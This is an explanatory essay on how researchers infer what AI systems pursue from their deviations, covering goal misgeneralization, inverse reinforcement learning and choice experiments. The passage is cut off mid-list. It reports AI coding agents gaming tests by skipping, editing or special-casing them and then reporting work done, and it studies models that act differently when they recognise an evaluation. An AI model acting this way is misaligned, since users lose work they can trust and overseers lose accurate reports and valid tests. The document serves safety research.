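# Inferring what an AI system is pursuing from the direction of its deviations

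## Deviations, targets and the rival explanations

AI systems sometimes deviate from their instructions or from what their developers intended. For example, a coding agent might disable a test that its user told it to leave alone, or a chatbot might praise a weak argument because the user has said they like it. Researchers want to know whether a system's deviations tend to bring about a particular outcome, called a target, and how an outsider could identify that target. They use methods from economics, statistics and the study of neural networks' internals. Part of this work is now called model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay arguing for more of it, describes it as establishing why a model took a bad action after someone has discovered the action.

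### The agent that ran past the coin

In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), researchers trained a neural-network agent to play CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin at random places in the level, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end.

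Its training record could not have revealed this. "Reach the coin" and "move right" recommend the same actions whenever the coin is at the far right, so a successful run is about equally probable under either description. Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

odds of "move right" after a run = odds before × P(run | "move right") / P(run | "reach the coin")

In the training levels, the fraction is close to 1, so even a million successes leave the odds unchanged. When the coin is in the middle of the level, the fraction is large if the agent runs straight past it.

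The errors were also competent. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles on its way to the wrong place. If it had blundered about, the natural conclusion would have been that it could no longer play. Langosco and colleagues quantified this contrast by comparing the probability of an observed path under a mixture of goal-directed agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. A policy is the mapping from situations to action probabilities that a trained system implements. In a small grid world, a path leading neatly to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when started elsewhere, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

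Success rates can hide all of this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a policy that only cycled through three rightward moves picked it up in 55.50%. Without that baseline, the agent's rate looks like partial success.

The errors alone did not identify one target, because they fitted both "move right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different proxy for the coin from the part that chose the agent's moves. The problem was fairly easy to prevent in this game. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels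 greatly reduced it, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere.

Saying that this agent was "pursuing" rightward movement means only that a short description predicts what it does across many situations, including new ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines a model's motivations in roughly this way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes such motivations, adds that the description does not imply a motive-shaped mechanism inside the model. Calling this a pursuit also does not require the agent to have inner experience. Such a description can fail when one circuit in a model drives an action while another registers disapproval of it, because no simple factor may then predict much of what the model does.

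### How training leaves a target nobody chose

Language models acquire their behaviour in stages. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a test suite, a human evaluator or a reward model (a second network trained to predict people's ratings). The score is called the reward, and the rule that assigns it is the reward function. Training makes whatever preceded high scores more likely to recur. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),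 recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use.

Nobody writes a target into the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes two ways a system can acquire an unwanted one. In specification gaming, a flawed reward function or flawed training data rewards something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralization, the reward may be correct, but several goals fit the training data and the system learns an unintended one, as the CoinRun agent did.

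*The behavioral selection model* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Some of the tests will contain errors. An agent that aims only to satisfy the correct tests earns less reward than one that also satisfies the erroneous tests and does whatever the reward model scores highly, so training favours the second. But many different motivations could produce the second agent's behaviour. It might pursue reward for its own sake, or it might pursue a distant goal and collect reward because developers deploy high-scoring models. It might instead have many narrow tendencies, each tuned to one part of the grader. It might also combine these. *What goals will AIs have?*, a survey of hypotheses about future systems, cites a small network trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. The network appears to have learned to go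 to that region first and look for the cheese only once there.

### One skipped test, six explanations

Coding agents provide many examples of deviations. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with tests, including skipping them, as a known form of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well while defeating the purpose of the score. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, 57.1% of judgements classed the agent's final submission as reward hacking.

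For example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug and get the test suite passing, and forbids changes to the tests. One test keeps failing. The agent marks it "skip", the suite passes, and the agent reports that the work is done.

The agent may have an alternative objective, a target other than the intended one that it pursues in varied situations and by varied means. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to get its code changes deployed, whatever their quality, and a failing test blocks deployment. A reward-seeking agent skips the test because it believes its grader rewards a passing suite, so its behaviour depends on that belief. Overpursuit of the task is closer to what the user asked for, since the agent is trying to finish the assigned job but gives too little weight to the limits on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls harmful action in the narrow pursuit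 of a task "recklessness".

The skip may also serve no target. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) that a model could add skip marks to difficult tests from a narrow learned rule, without reasoning about reward. That would be a habit, a response triggered by a cue. The skip could also come from a misreading, in which the agent holds a false belief, for instance that the ban covers the tests' contents but not skip marks. And because a policy assigns probabilities to actions, some deviations are noise, variation between repeated runs that favours no consistent outcome.

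All six fit the single observation. They come apart when something in the situation changes.

| Explanation | The test files become read-only | The agent learns that its grader ignores the tests and reads the code | The user adds that the ban covers skip marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative objective (getting code deployed) | Finds another way to get the change through | Keeps doing whatever gets code deployed | Complies unless that costs it the deployment |
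| Reward-seeking | Finds another way to a passing score | Drops the skip and works on how the code looks | Complies if it infers that the grader checks |
| Overpursuit of the task | Finds another way, perhaps across another limit | Changes little, since the user still wants a passing suite | Skips less, but oversteps limits the user left out |
| Habit | Tries the skip, fails, and has no substitute | Changes nothing | Changes little unless the cue disappears |
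| Misreading | Leaves the test failing and reports it | Changes nothing | Stops |
| Noise | Makes scattered errors | Makes scattered errors | Makes scattered errors |

No single column separates all six rows, so one experiment is rarely enough. The entries are also idealised, because a real agent may have learned two of these things at once.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran experiments close to the table's first and last columns, using models from that year. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification, told the agents that the specification took priority, and counted every pass as a violation. On one version built from multi-file software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of these impossible tasks. Making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly edited the tests, but it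 left other methods available, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass it. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 spread their violations over four methods, using each more than 14% of the time. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their violations. Using varied methods to reach the same result fits a model pursuing a target. Relying on a single method fits a habit, but it fits equally well a model pursuing a target whose easiest route is open.

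The wording of the prompt sometimes had a large effect. On short, single-file problems, telling the agent to stop and explain any flawed test cut GPT-5's rate of violating the specification from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. GPT-5's fall could mean that the prompt cleared up a misunderstanding, but it would also fit a reward-seeker that took the prompt as a hint about what the grader checks, or an overzealous agent that gave the limit more weight. On the multi-file projects the prompt mattered much less, and loosening it raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%. Letting agents flag a task for human attention and stop had a larger effect there. GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed far less. The systems had violated the specification at similar rates before this change, so their different responses to it suggest that the violations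 did not all have one cause. Prompting is also not a dependable fix, since reminding agents in *BAITBENCH* about the validity of their results did not reliably reduce reward hacking.

### Whether the system knew

Safety researchers often sort deviations by a coarser question, whether the system knew it was causing harm. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent, and a mistake when it did not know its output would lead to such harm. They use "know" broadly, to cover any factor behind the output that the system could in principle have predicted. This includes factors that it cannot put into words but that researchers could read from its internal activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. An assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral,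 because it had no access to the fact that made the joke harmful. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* draws the distinction more narrowly, by whether the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead.

Alternative objectives and reward-seeking will usually count as misalignment, and noise as a mistake. Overpursuit depends on whether the system registered the limit it crossed. The classification of habit depends on the wording, because Shah and colleagues include "instinctive" biases in what a system knows, while the narrower version seems to leave them out. Misreading is also hard to classify in some cases. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system that training rewards for undetected fraud until it sincerely believes its trades are legitimate. They class this as misalignment because training selected the false belief. Anthropic has had to retract strong claims about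 its models' beliefs that rested only on what the models wrote in their chain of thought, which is an obvious place to look for what a system knew.

### What depends on the answer

The right remedy for a deviation depends on why the model deviated. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* considers a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. A filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, but a model that meant to escape monitoring will work around the filter. The essay also collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have benign explanations. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only a specified tool and broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. It stopped doing so once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed. Because these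 cases were chosen to make a point, they give no estimate of how often alarm is justified, but they do show how easily a bad action suggests the wrong motive.

A clearer instruction would fix the skipped test if the agent misread the original, and an automatic check that rejects skip marks might fix it if the cause was habit. Overpursuit calls for training that gives limits more weight, and for permissions that keep the agent away from things it should not touch. Reward-seeking is harder to fix. Developers can repair the grader, but Højmark and colleagues warn that training against the misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward and leave its tendency to seek reward in place. An agent with an alternative objective could treat each of these measures as another obstacle to that objective.

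The rival explanations also lead to different forecasts. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, argues that AIs that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently after deployment. An agent that hacks its reward through a collection of separate habits is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in its training, whereas a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to find new strategies as they become available. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a drive to do well in training and evaluations. It treats systems with this drive as safer in many ways than schemers, which seek good scores as a means to long-term power, and proposes mitigations specific to fitness-seekers.

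Testing may not distinguish a reward-seeker from a system that does what its developers intended, because the two can behave identically while a grader is watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that over the preceding year it had become more common for models to tell test settings from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that leaves every test file alone during an evaluation may be following the rule, or it may have noticed that it is being tested.

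## What behaviour can and cannot reveal in theory

The problem of inferring goals from behaviour is older than language models. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, a method called revealed preference, and in the late 1990s computer scientists took up a version of the problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Their theorems describe what an observer with unlimited data could and could not learn about an agent's goals.

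### Recovering a reward from choices

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's return is the discounted total:

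G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Reinforcement learning takes the reward function R as given and searches for such a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and searches for an R that would make that policy optimal.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) characterised the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To select a single reward, they suggested choosing the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. A computer can find this reward efficiently, but the selection rule is a heuristic that the behaviour itself does not support.

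Real agents also make mistakes, and one slip would rule out every reward under which the action was suboptimal. The usual repair is the Boltzmann choice model, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β A(s, a)) / Σ exp(β A(s, a′)), summing over all available actions a′

A(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a, minus the best available from s overall. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. If a shortcut is worth one unit more than an honest fix, the odds of the shortcut are about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1 and about 20 to 1 when β is 3. Under this model, most behaviour also rules out the zero reward, since an agent with that reward would choose at random.

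Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential rule to whole paths. They described each path by a list of feature counts f, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these, θ·f. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the average feature counts seen in the data. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference among paths:

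P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1

The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The action-level model splits the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The path-level model gives each route a third. An analyst who applied the action-level model to a driver who uses all three routes equally would infer that the driver dislikes the separate one.

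Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.79% of its distance with the actual one, compared with 77.30% for the action-level model and 72.38% for a model that predicted the fastest route. But if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a policy that matches the drivers' feature counts earns as much reward as the drivers did, whatever the true weights are. A fitted reward can therefore predict behaviour well without being the agent's actual reward.

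### Which ambiguities remain

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the Boltzmann model, only the product of the rationality parameter β and the reward R affects choices, so an erratic agent with a lot at stake looks the same as a careful agent with little at stake, unless the observer learns β some other way.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and changes the reward to

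R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path, the amount added for arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is equal for all paths that start in the same state, so the ranking of those paths does not change.

For example, a coding agent must get a test suite to pass before it can deploy its change, and γ is 0.9. R₁ gives a reward of 1 for deployment and 0 for passing. Let Φ be 1 in the state where the suite has passed and 0 elsewhere. R₂ then gives 0.9 for passing, 0 for deployment, and −1 for abandoning the change after a pass. R₁ looks like a desire for deployment and R₂ like a desire for passing tests. Yet under both, a deployed change has a return of 0.9, an abandoned one has a return of 0, and the same actions are optimal in every environment. This ambiguity is harmless for prediction, but it can mislead anyone who infers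 an agent's motives from a reconstructed reward function, including one reconstructed from a language model.

Moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action can also leave the expected reward unchanged. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 1 for each gives the same expected reward as 2 for one and 0 for the other. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward would go undetected with unlimited data of various kinds. The table gives their main results for a single, fixed environment.

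| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann policy with known β, or its maximum-entropy counterpart | Potential shaping, and redistribution among an action's outcomes |
| Paths sampled from either of those policies | The same, plus the reward of steps the agent can never reach |
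| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal Φ in all starting states, and the reward of unreachable steps |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete paths | The same as for noisy comparisons, plus the scale of the reward |
| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | Only the reward of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of path fragments | The reward of impossible steps, its scale, and in some environments more |

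Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate shows how close two values are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this holds only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

Most of these ambiguities don't matter to someone who only wants an optimal policy for the environment that supplied the data. An investigator of deviations wants to know what the system will do elsewhere, and there redistribution can be a serious problem. Suppose a deployment script sends half of all changes to a human reviewer and lets the other half through. An agent that gains 2 from each reviewed change is exactly as willing to run the script as one that gains 2 from each unreviewed change. If the script stops sending changes for review, only the second agent still has a reason to run it. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change,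 a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can imply almost anything in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as both agents' rewards do in this example.

Watching both agents use both versions of the script would have distinguished them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an analyst who has observed one maximum-entropy policy in a single environment can still choose one number freely for every state when inferring the reward. For agents of this type, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. An investigator can rarely adjust how much a language model discounts the future, but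 can easily change its environment.

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard choice models are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that eliminating either these errors or the ambiguity of rewards is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

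### The same choices from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who does not know the agent's choice rule. They split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which converts a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. They assumed the observer knows π completely, so more data could not help. They proved that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, because a planner can ignore its input and always output π.

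The coding agent from the previous section, which had one failing test and orders to leave the tests alone, had three options. It could skip the test, fix the bug, or report the failure and stop. It skipped the test, and each of these agents would have done the same:

| Agent | Reward for skipping | Reward for fixing | Reward for reporting | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 2 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest |
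| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −2 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest |
| Fixed rule, with no reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Skips if it can, otherwise fixes, otherwise reports |

If the test files become read-only and skipping is impossible, all three fix the bug. They also act alike under every other set of options. The earlier comparison of six explanations used this change to expose a habit. That works only if we assume a habit covers few situations, because a rule long enough to cover every situation would also fix the bug.

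Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which pair is right, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed rule comes very close to that minimum, since it needs only the shortest program for the policy and a reward of zero. Turning the rational pair into the anti-rational one takes two minus signs, which add very little complexity. The argument assumes a programming language that can express such small operations briefly, and someone could contrive a language in which it fails. Counting running time as well as length does not settle the choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, more loosely, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more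 complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. That argument depends on human biases and may not carry over to AI systems.

The theorem limits forecasting less than it first appears to, because all three agents have the same policy and so do the same thing in every situation, including new ones. The differences between the agents matter when someone changes the planner but keeps the reward, for instance by correcting what they take to be the agent's mistakes. They also matter a great deal when a machine tries to serve a person by inferring what the person wants, which was the case Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. If the machine cannot rule out any reward, then whatever policy it follows, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

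Different combinations of beliefs and goals can likewise produce the same behaviour. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, and she calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has a stronger one. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer who could tell what each part of her reasoning represents could distinguish them, because in the first case she compares cards and in the second she assesses Bob. An investigator faces the same problem when an AI system's deviation could be either a misreading or the pursuit of an unwanted target.

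Breaking such ties requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. For AI systems, the most common assumption is that the system usually chooses the option with the higher reward under its own reward function, which rules out the anti-rational agent. This is easier to defend for a trained system than for a person, because training favoured actions that scored well and developers can check the system's competence on tasks with known goals. But this defence assumes that the same planner operates on those tasks and in the case under investigation. The assumption also works badly when errors are systematic. If an agent always fails to see that a skip mark counts as changing a test, the repeated mistake will be interpreted under the Boltzmann model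 as a preference for skipping.

Researchers can relax the assumption by estimating the planner as well. Some add specific biases to the choice model, and others learn the model from data. Everitt and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a language model's capabilities in controlled tasks and then comparing its behaviour with the best those capabilities would allow.

Excluding the fixed rule requires a different assumption, that a system cannot have a separate learned response for every situation it might meet. This is reasonable when a situation is truly new, but less so for a language model whose training data may have contained thousands of similar cases.

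### A hundred shortcuts against one

Under assumptions like these, each explanation assigns probabilities to what the system will do, and we can use Bayes' rule to update the odds between explanations as we observe its behaviour. For example, the coding agent's shortcuts could be explained by overpursuit of the task or by reward-seeking. If both explanations predict a shortcut with probability 0.8 in ordinary tests, observing a hundred shortcuts leaves the odds between them unchanged, just as the CoinRun agent's successful runs did for the explanations of its behaviour.

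Now the investigators tell the agent that its grader will ignore the test results and read only the code. Overpursuit still predicts a shortcut with probability 0.8, since the user still wants a passing suite, but reward-seeking predicts one with probability only 0.1. A single shortcut multiplies the odds by

0.8 / 0.1 = 8

in favour of overpursuit. An investigator who thought the explanations equally likely should now give overpursuit a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. One who began at 20 to 1 against it should still be at 2.5 to 1 against. If the agent takes no shortcut, the factor is 0.2 / 0.9, which favours reward-seeking by 4.5 to 1.

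Large samples can make up for a poor choice of situation only when the predictions differ at least slightly, and a slight difference requires many runs. If the two explanations predicted shortcuts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75, and the first were true, it would take about 300 runs on average to reach the same factor of 8. A small error in either predicted rate could produce or cancel the whole effect. The choice of situations therefore matters more than the number of deviations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar advantage in learning from people interactively, because a system that can choose its own queries can separate preferences from irrelevant noise.

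The factor of 8 depends on the estimate of 0.1, which assumes that the agent believes what the investigators told it about the grader. If there is an even chance that it does not, and a disbelieving reward-seeker takes the shortcut with its usual probability of 0.8, then the probability of a shortcut under reward-seeking rises to 0.45 and the factor falls to about 1.8. Repeating the test helps very little if the agent disbelieves the message in every run or in none, since even a thousand shortcuts cannot raise the factor above 2. A different message, or a different way of separating the two explanations, would add more evidence than another thousand runs.

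### When the system can recognise the test

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is assessing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops that assumption. A hypothesis θ about a system's alignment determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is anything the system can observe that correlates with being tested. Two hypotheses are "normatively indistinguishable" under a set of tests if they give every possible test result the same probability.

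The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that policies may depend on z, and that at least two hypotheses agree on all the interactions the evaluator sees but differ elsewhere. The proof multiplies the probabilities of successive actions. Since the two policies agree at every step, every record has the same probability under both, so no procedure based on the records can do better than guessing between them.

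The last assumption comes close to stating the conclusion. An evaluator cannot distinguish two policies that agree in every case it observes, whether or not the system recognises tests. Recognition makes such a pair plausible. A system that recognises tests needs only one rule, to behave well whenever it detects one, and more tests of the same recognisable kind would not reveal how it behaves elsewhere. A system that could not recognise tests would need a great deal of luck to pass thousands of varied ones while misbehaving elsewhere.

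In one simulation of this effect, an agent crosses a grid containing lava, and guardrails surround the safe bridge in every test layout. One hand-written policy always avoids the lava. Another avoids it when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In simulated deployment, where half of the layouts had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. An evaluator who thought to remove the guardrails during testing would have found the difference almost at once, but finding it is much harder when nobody knows which features the system uses to recognise a test.

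Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. With the original wording, it gave the right label every time on new prompts. When that wording was paraphrased, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two-thirds. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples can install such a switch, though this one depended heavily on exact wording. It provides little evidence about how often training produces one unintentionally.

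The paper also derives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in deployment can diverge:

V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

V is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any action or set of actions. R is the setting, and I(Z; R) measures, in nats, how much the system's observations Z reveal about it. If tests and real use are equally common and the system's best guess about which one it is in is right only 55% of the time, the difference cannot exceed 10 percentage points. Making tests harder to recognise therefore lowers this limit by a calculable amount, but a 10-point difference is still large enough to include rare, serious actions. The observations include the tasks themselves, so the limit is useful only if the tests closely resemble real work.

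Models already show some ability to recognise tests, so the assumption about z is realistic. Santos-Grueiro proposes observing more than behaviour, such as a model's internal activations, since two systems may compute the same action differently, but does not conclude that behavioural testing is useless or that a compliant model is deceptive. If a system suppresses some deviations whenever it suspects a test, the deviations that investigators collect in tests are a biased sample, and the missing ones may point in a different direction.

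### Whether goals are in the system or in the description

The results so far concern which goal a system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) disputes that this question has an objective answer. It mainly criticises a definition by MacDermott and colleagues (2024), under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. The standard example is a mouse in a maze. If the mouse keeps moving towards the cheese, we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get the cheese.

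Rajcic and Søgaard object that a goal can always be described more finely or more coarsely. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or relief from hunger, and the definition gives no way to choose among these. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the absurd conclusion that a wandering mouse is therefore pursuing cheese by proving that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting a goal also depends on how someone models the situation. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's and exact calculation soon becomes infeasible.

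They argue that looking inside the system does not settle the matter either. Different mechanisms can produce the same pursuit, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow has no representation of cheese. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at identifying the task. This is weak evidence about current methods, which usually read the activations of one network as it processes known inputs. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well the observer's model fits the system. Several descriptions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

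The best reply is to accept much of this and judge an attribution by its predictions. "Wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" are different claims if the mouse might meet a piece of brie, and its response to the brie will show which is right. In the maze with no cheese, the rival descriptions predict the same thing, just as both explanations gave 0.8 in the ordinary tests, and the remedy is again to change the situation. If two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, as the two rewards related by potential shaping do, an investigator who only wants to forecast behaviour can treat them as one. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using goal measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

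The result still depends partly on the observer, who has to choose the candidate goals, the range of situations and the standard for a good prediction. Observers who make the same choices will get the same result. For example, they would all find that "move right" predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "reach the coin" did.

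## Choice experiments: do a system's choices fit one ranking?

An observer who judges possible goals by how well they predict a system's behavior first needs some candidates. Choice experiments are a way to find them without guessing. Experimenters give the system many pairs of outcomes, record which it picks, and check whether a single ranking accounts for the picks. If one does, the top-ranked outcome is a candidate goal. In these experiments, "prefers" means only "chooses more often".

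### From pairs to scores

Experimenters assign each outcome a number, its score, and usually assume the Boltzmann choice model, which for two options reduces to

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of X − score of Y)))

Suppose a coding agent's scores are 1 for deploying a change, 0 for sending it to review and −1 for abandoning it. The formula predicts that the agent will pick deployment over review about 73% of the time, and review over abandonment equally often. It will pick deployment over abandonment about 88% of the time, because those scores differ by 2 instead of 1. An experimenter can calculate this third rate from the first two without observing the third comparison. The held-out test checks such predictions by hiding some of the pairs, fitting scores to the rest, and counting how often the scores identify the more frequent choice in the hidden pairs. Random guessing would be right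 half the time.

Some patterns of choices fit no set of scores. Suppose the agent picks deployment over review 90% of the time, review over abandonment 90% of the time, and abandonment over deployment 90% of the time. The first two rates imply that it should pick deployment over abandonment almost 99% of the time, but it does so only 10% of the time. Adjusting the scores to improve one prediction makes another worse, so the best fit gives all three options equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

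Scores can reproduce almost any set of comparisons that contains no loop, so a good fit to a few pairs is weak evidence that a system's choices follow one ranking. With 24 outcomes, 24 scores have to fit 276 pairs and could easily fail to.

### Mazes with two objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran this test on agents whose training they controlled. Each agent was a neural network that learned to cross small random mazes to a goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Three colours and four shapes made twelve possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal that was red or black and had one of the four shapes, which brought the total to 108 agents.

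Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair to see which object it reached first, if either. These 108 agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so their training did not require consistent choices between two. They could have wandered, or responded to each pair in a way unrelated to how they responded to the others.

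Instead, one score per object predicted most of their choices. Brown and Young fitted Elo scores, the chess-rating version of the formula above, to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. They repeated this until they had held out every pair once. Across a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with an unrewarded object in the maze, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 89.73% of the time. This excludes near-ties, where the two objects' rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

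Shape usually counted for more than colour in the rankings. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, although the one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, also the colour of the walls, counted least.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The order of training mattered when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order. A deviation may therefore point towards something from an earlier stage of training, even if the latest stage never rewarded it.

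### Predicting a ranking from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's ranking from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training using ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters.

1. Describe each object by a vector φ of ten zeros and ones, which mark its colour and shape.
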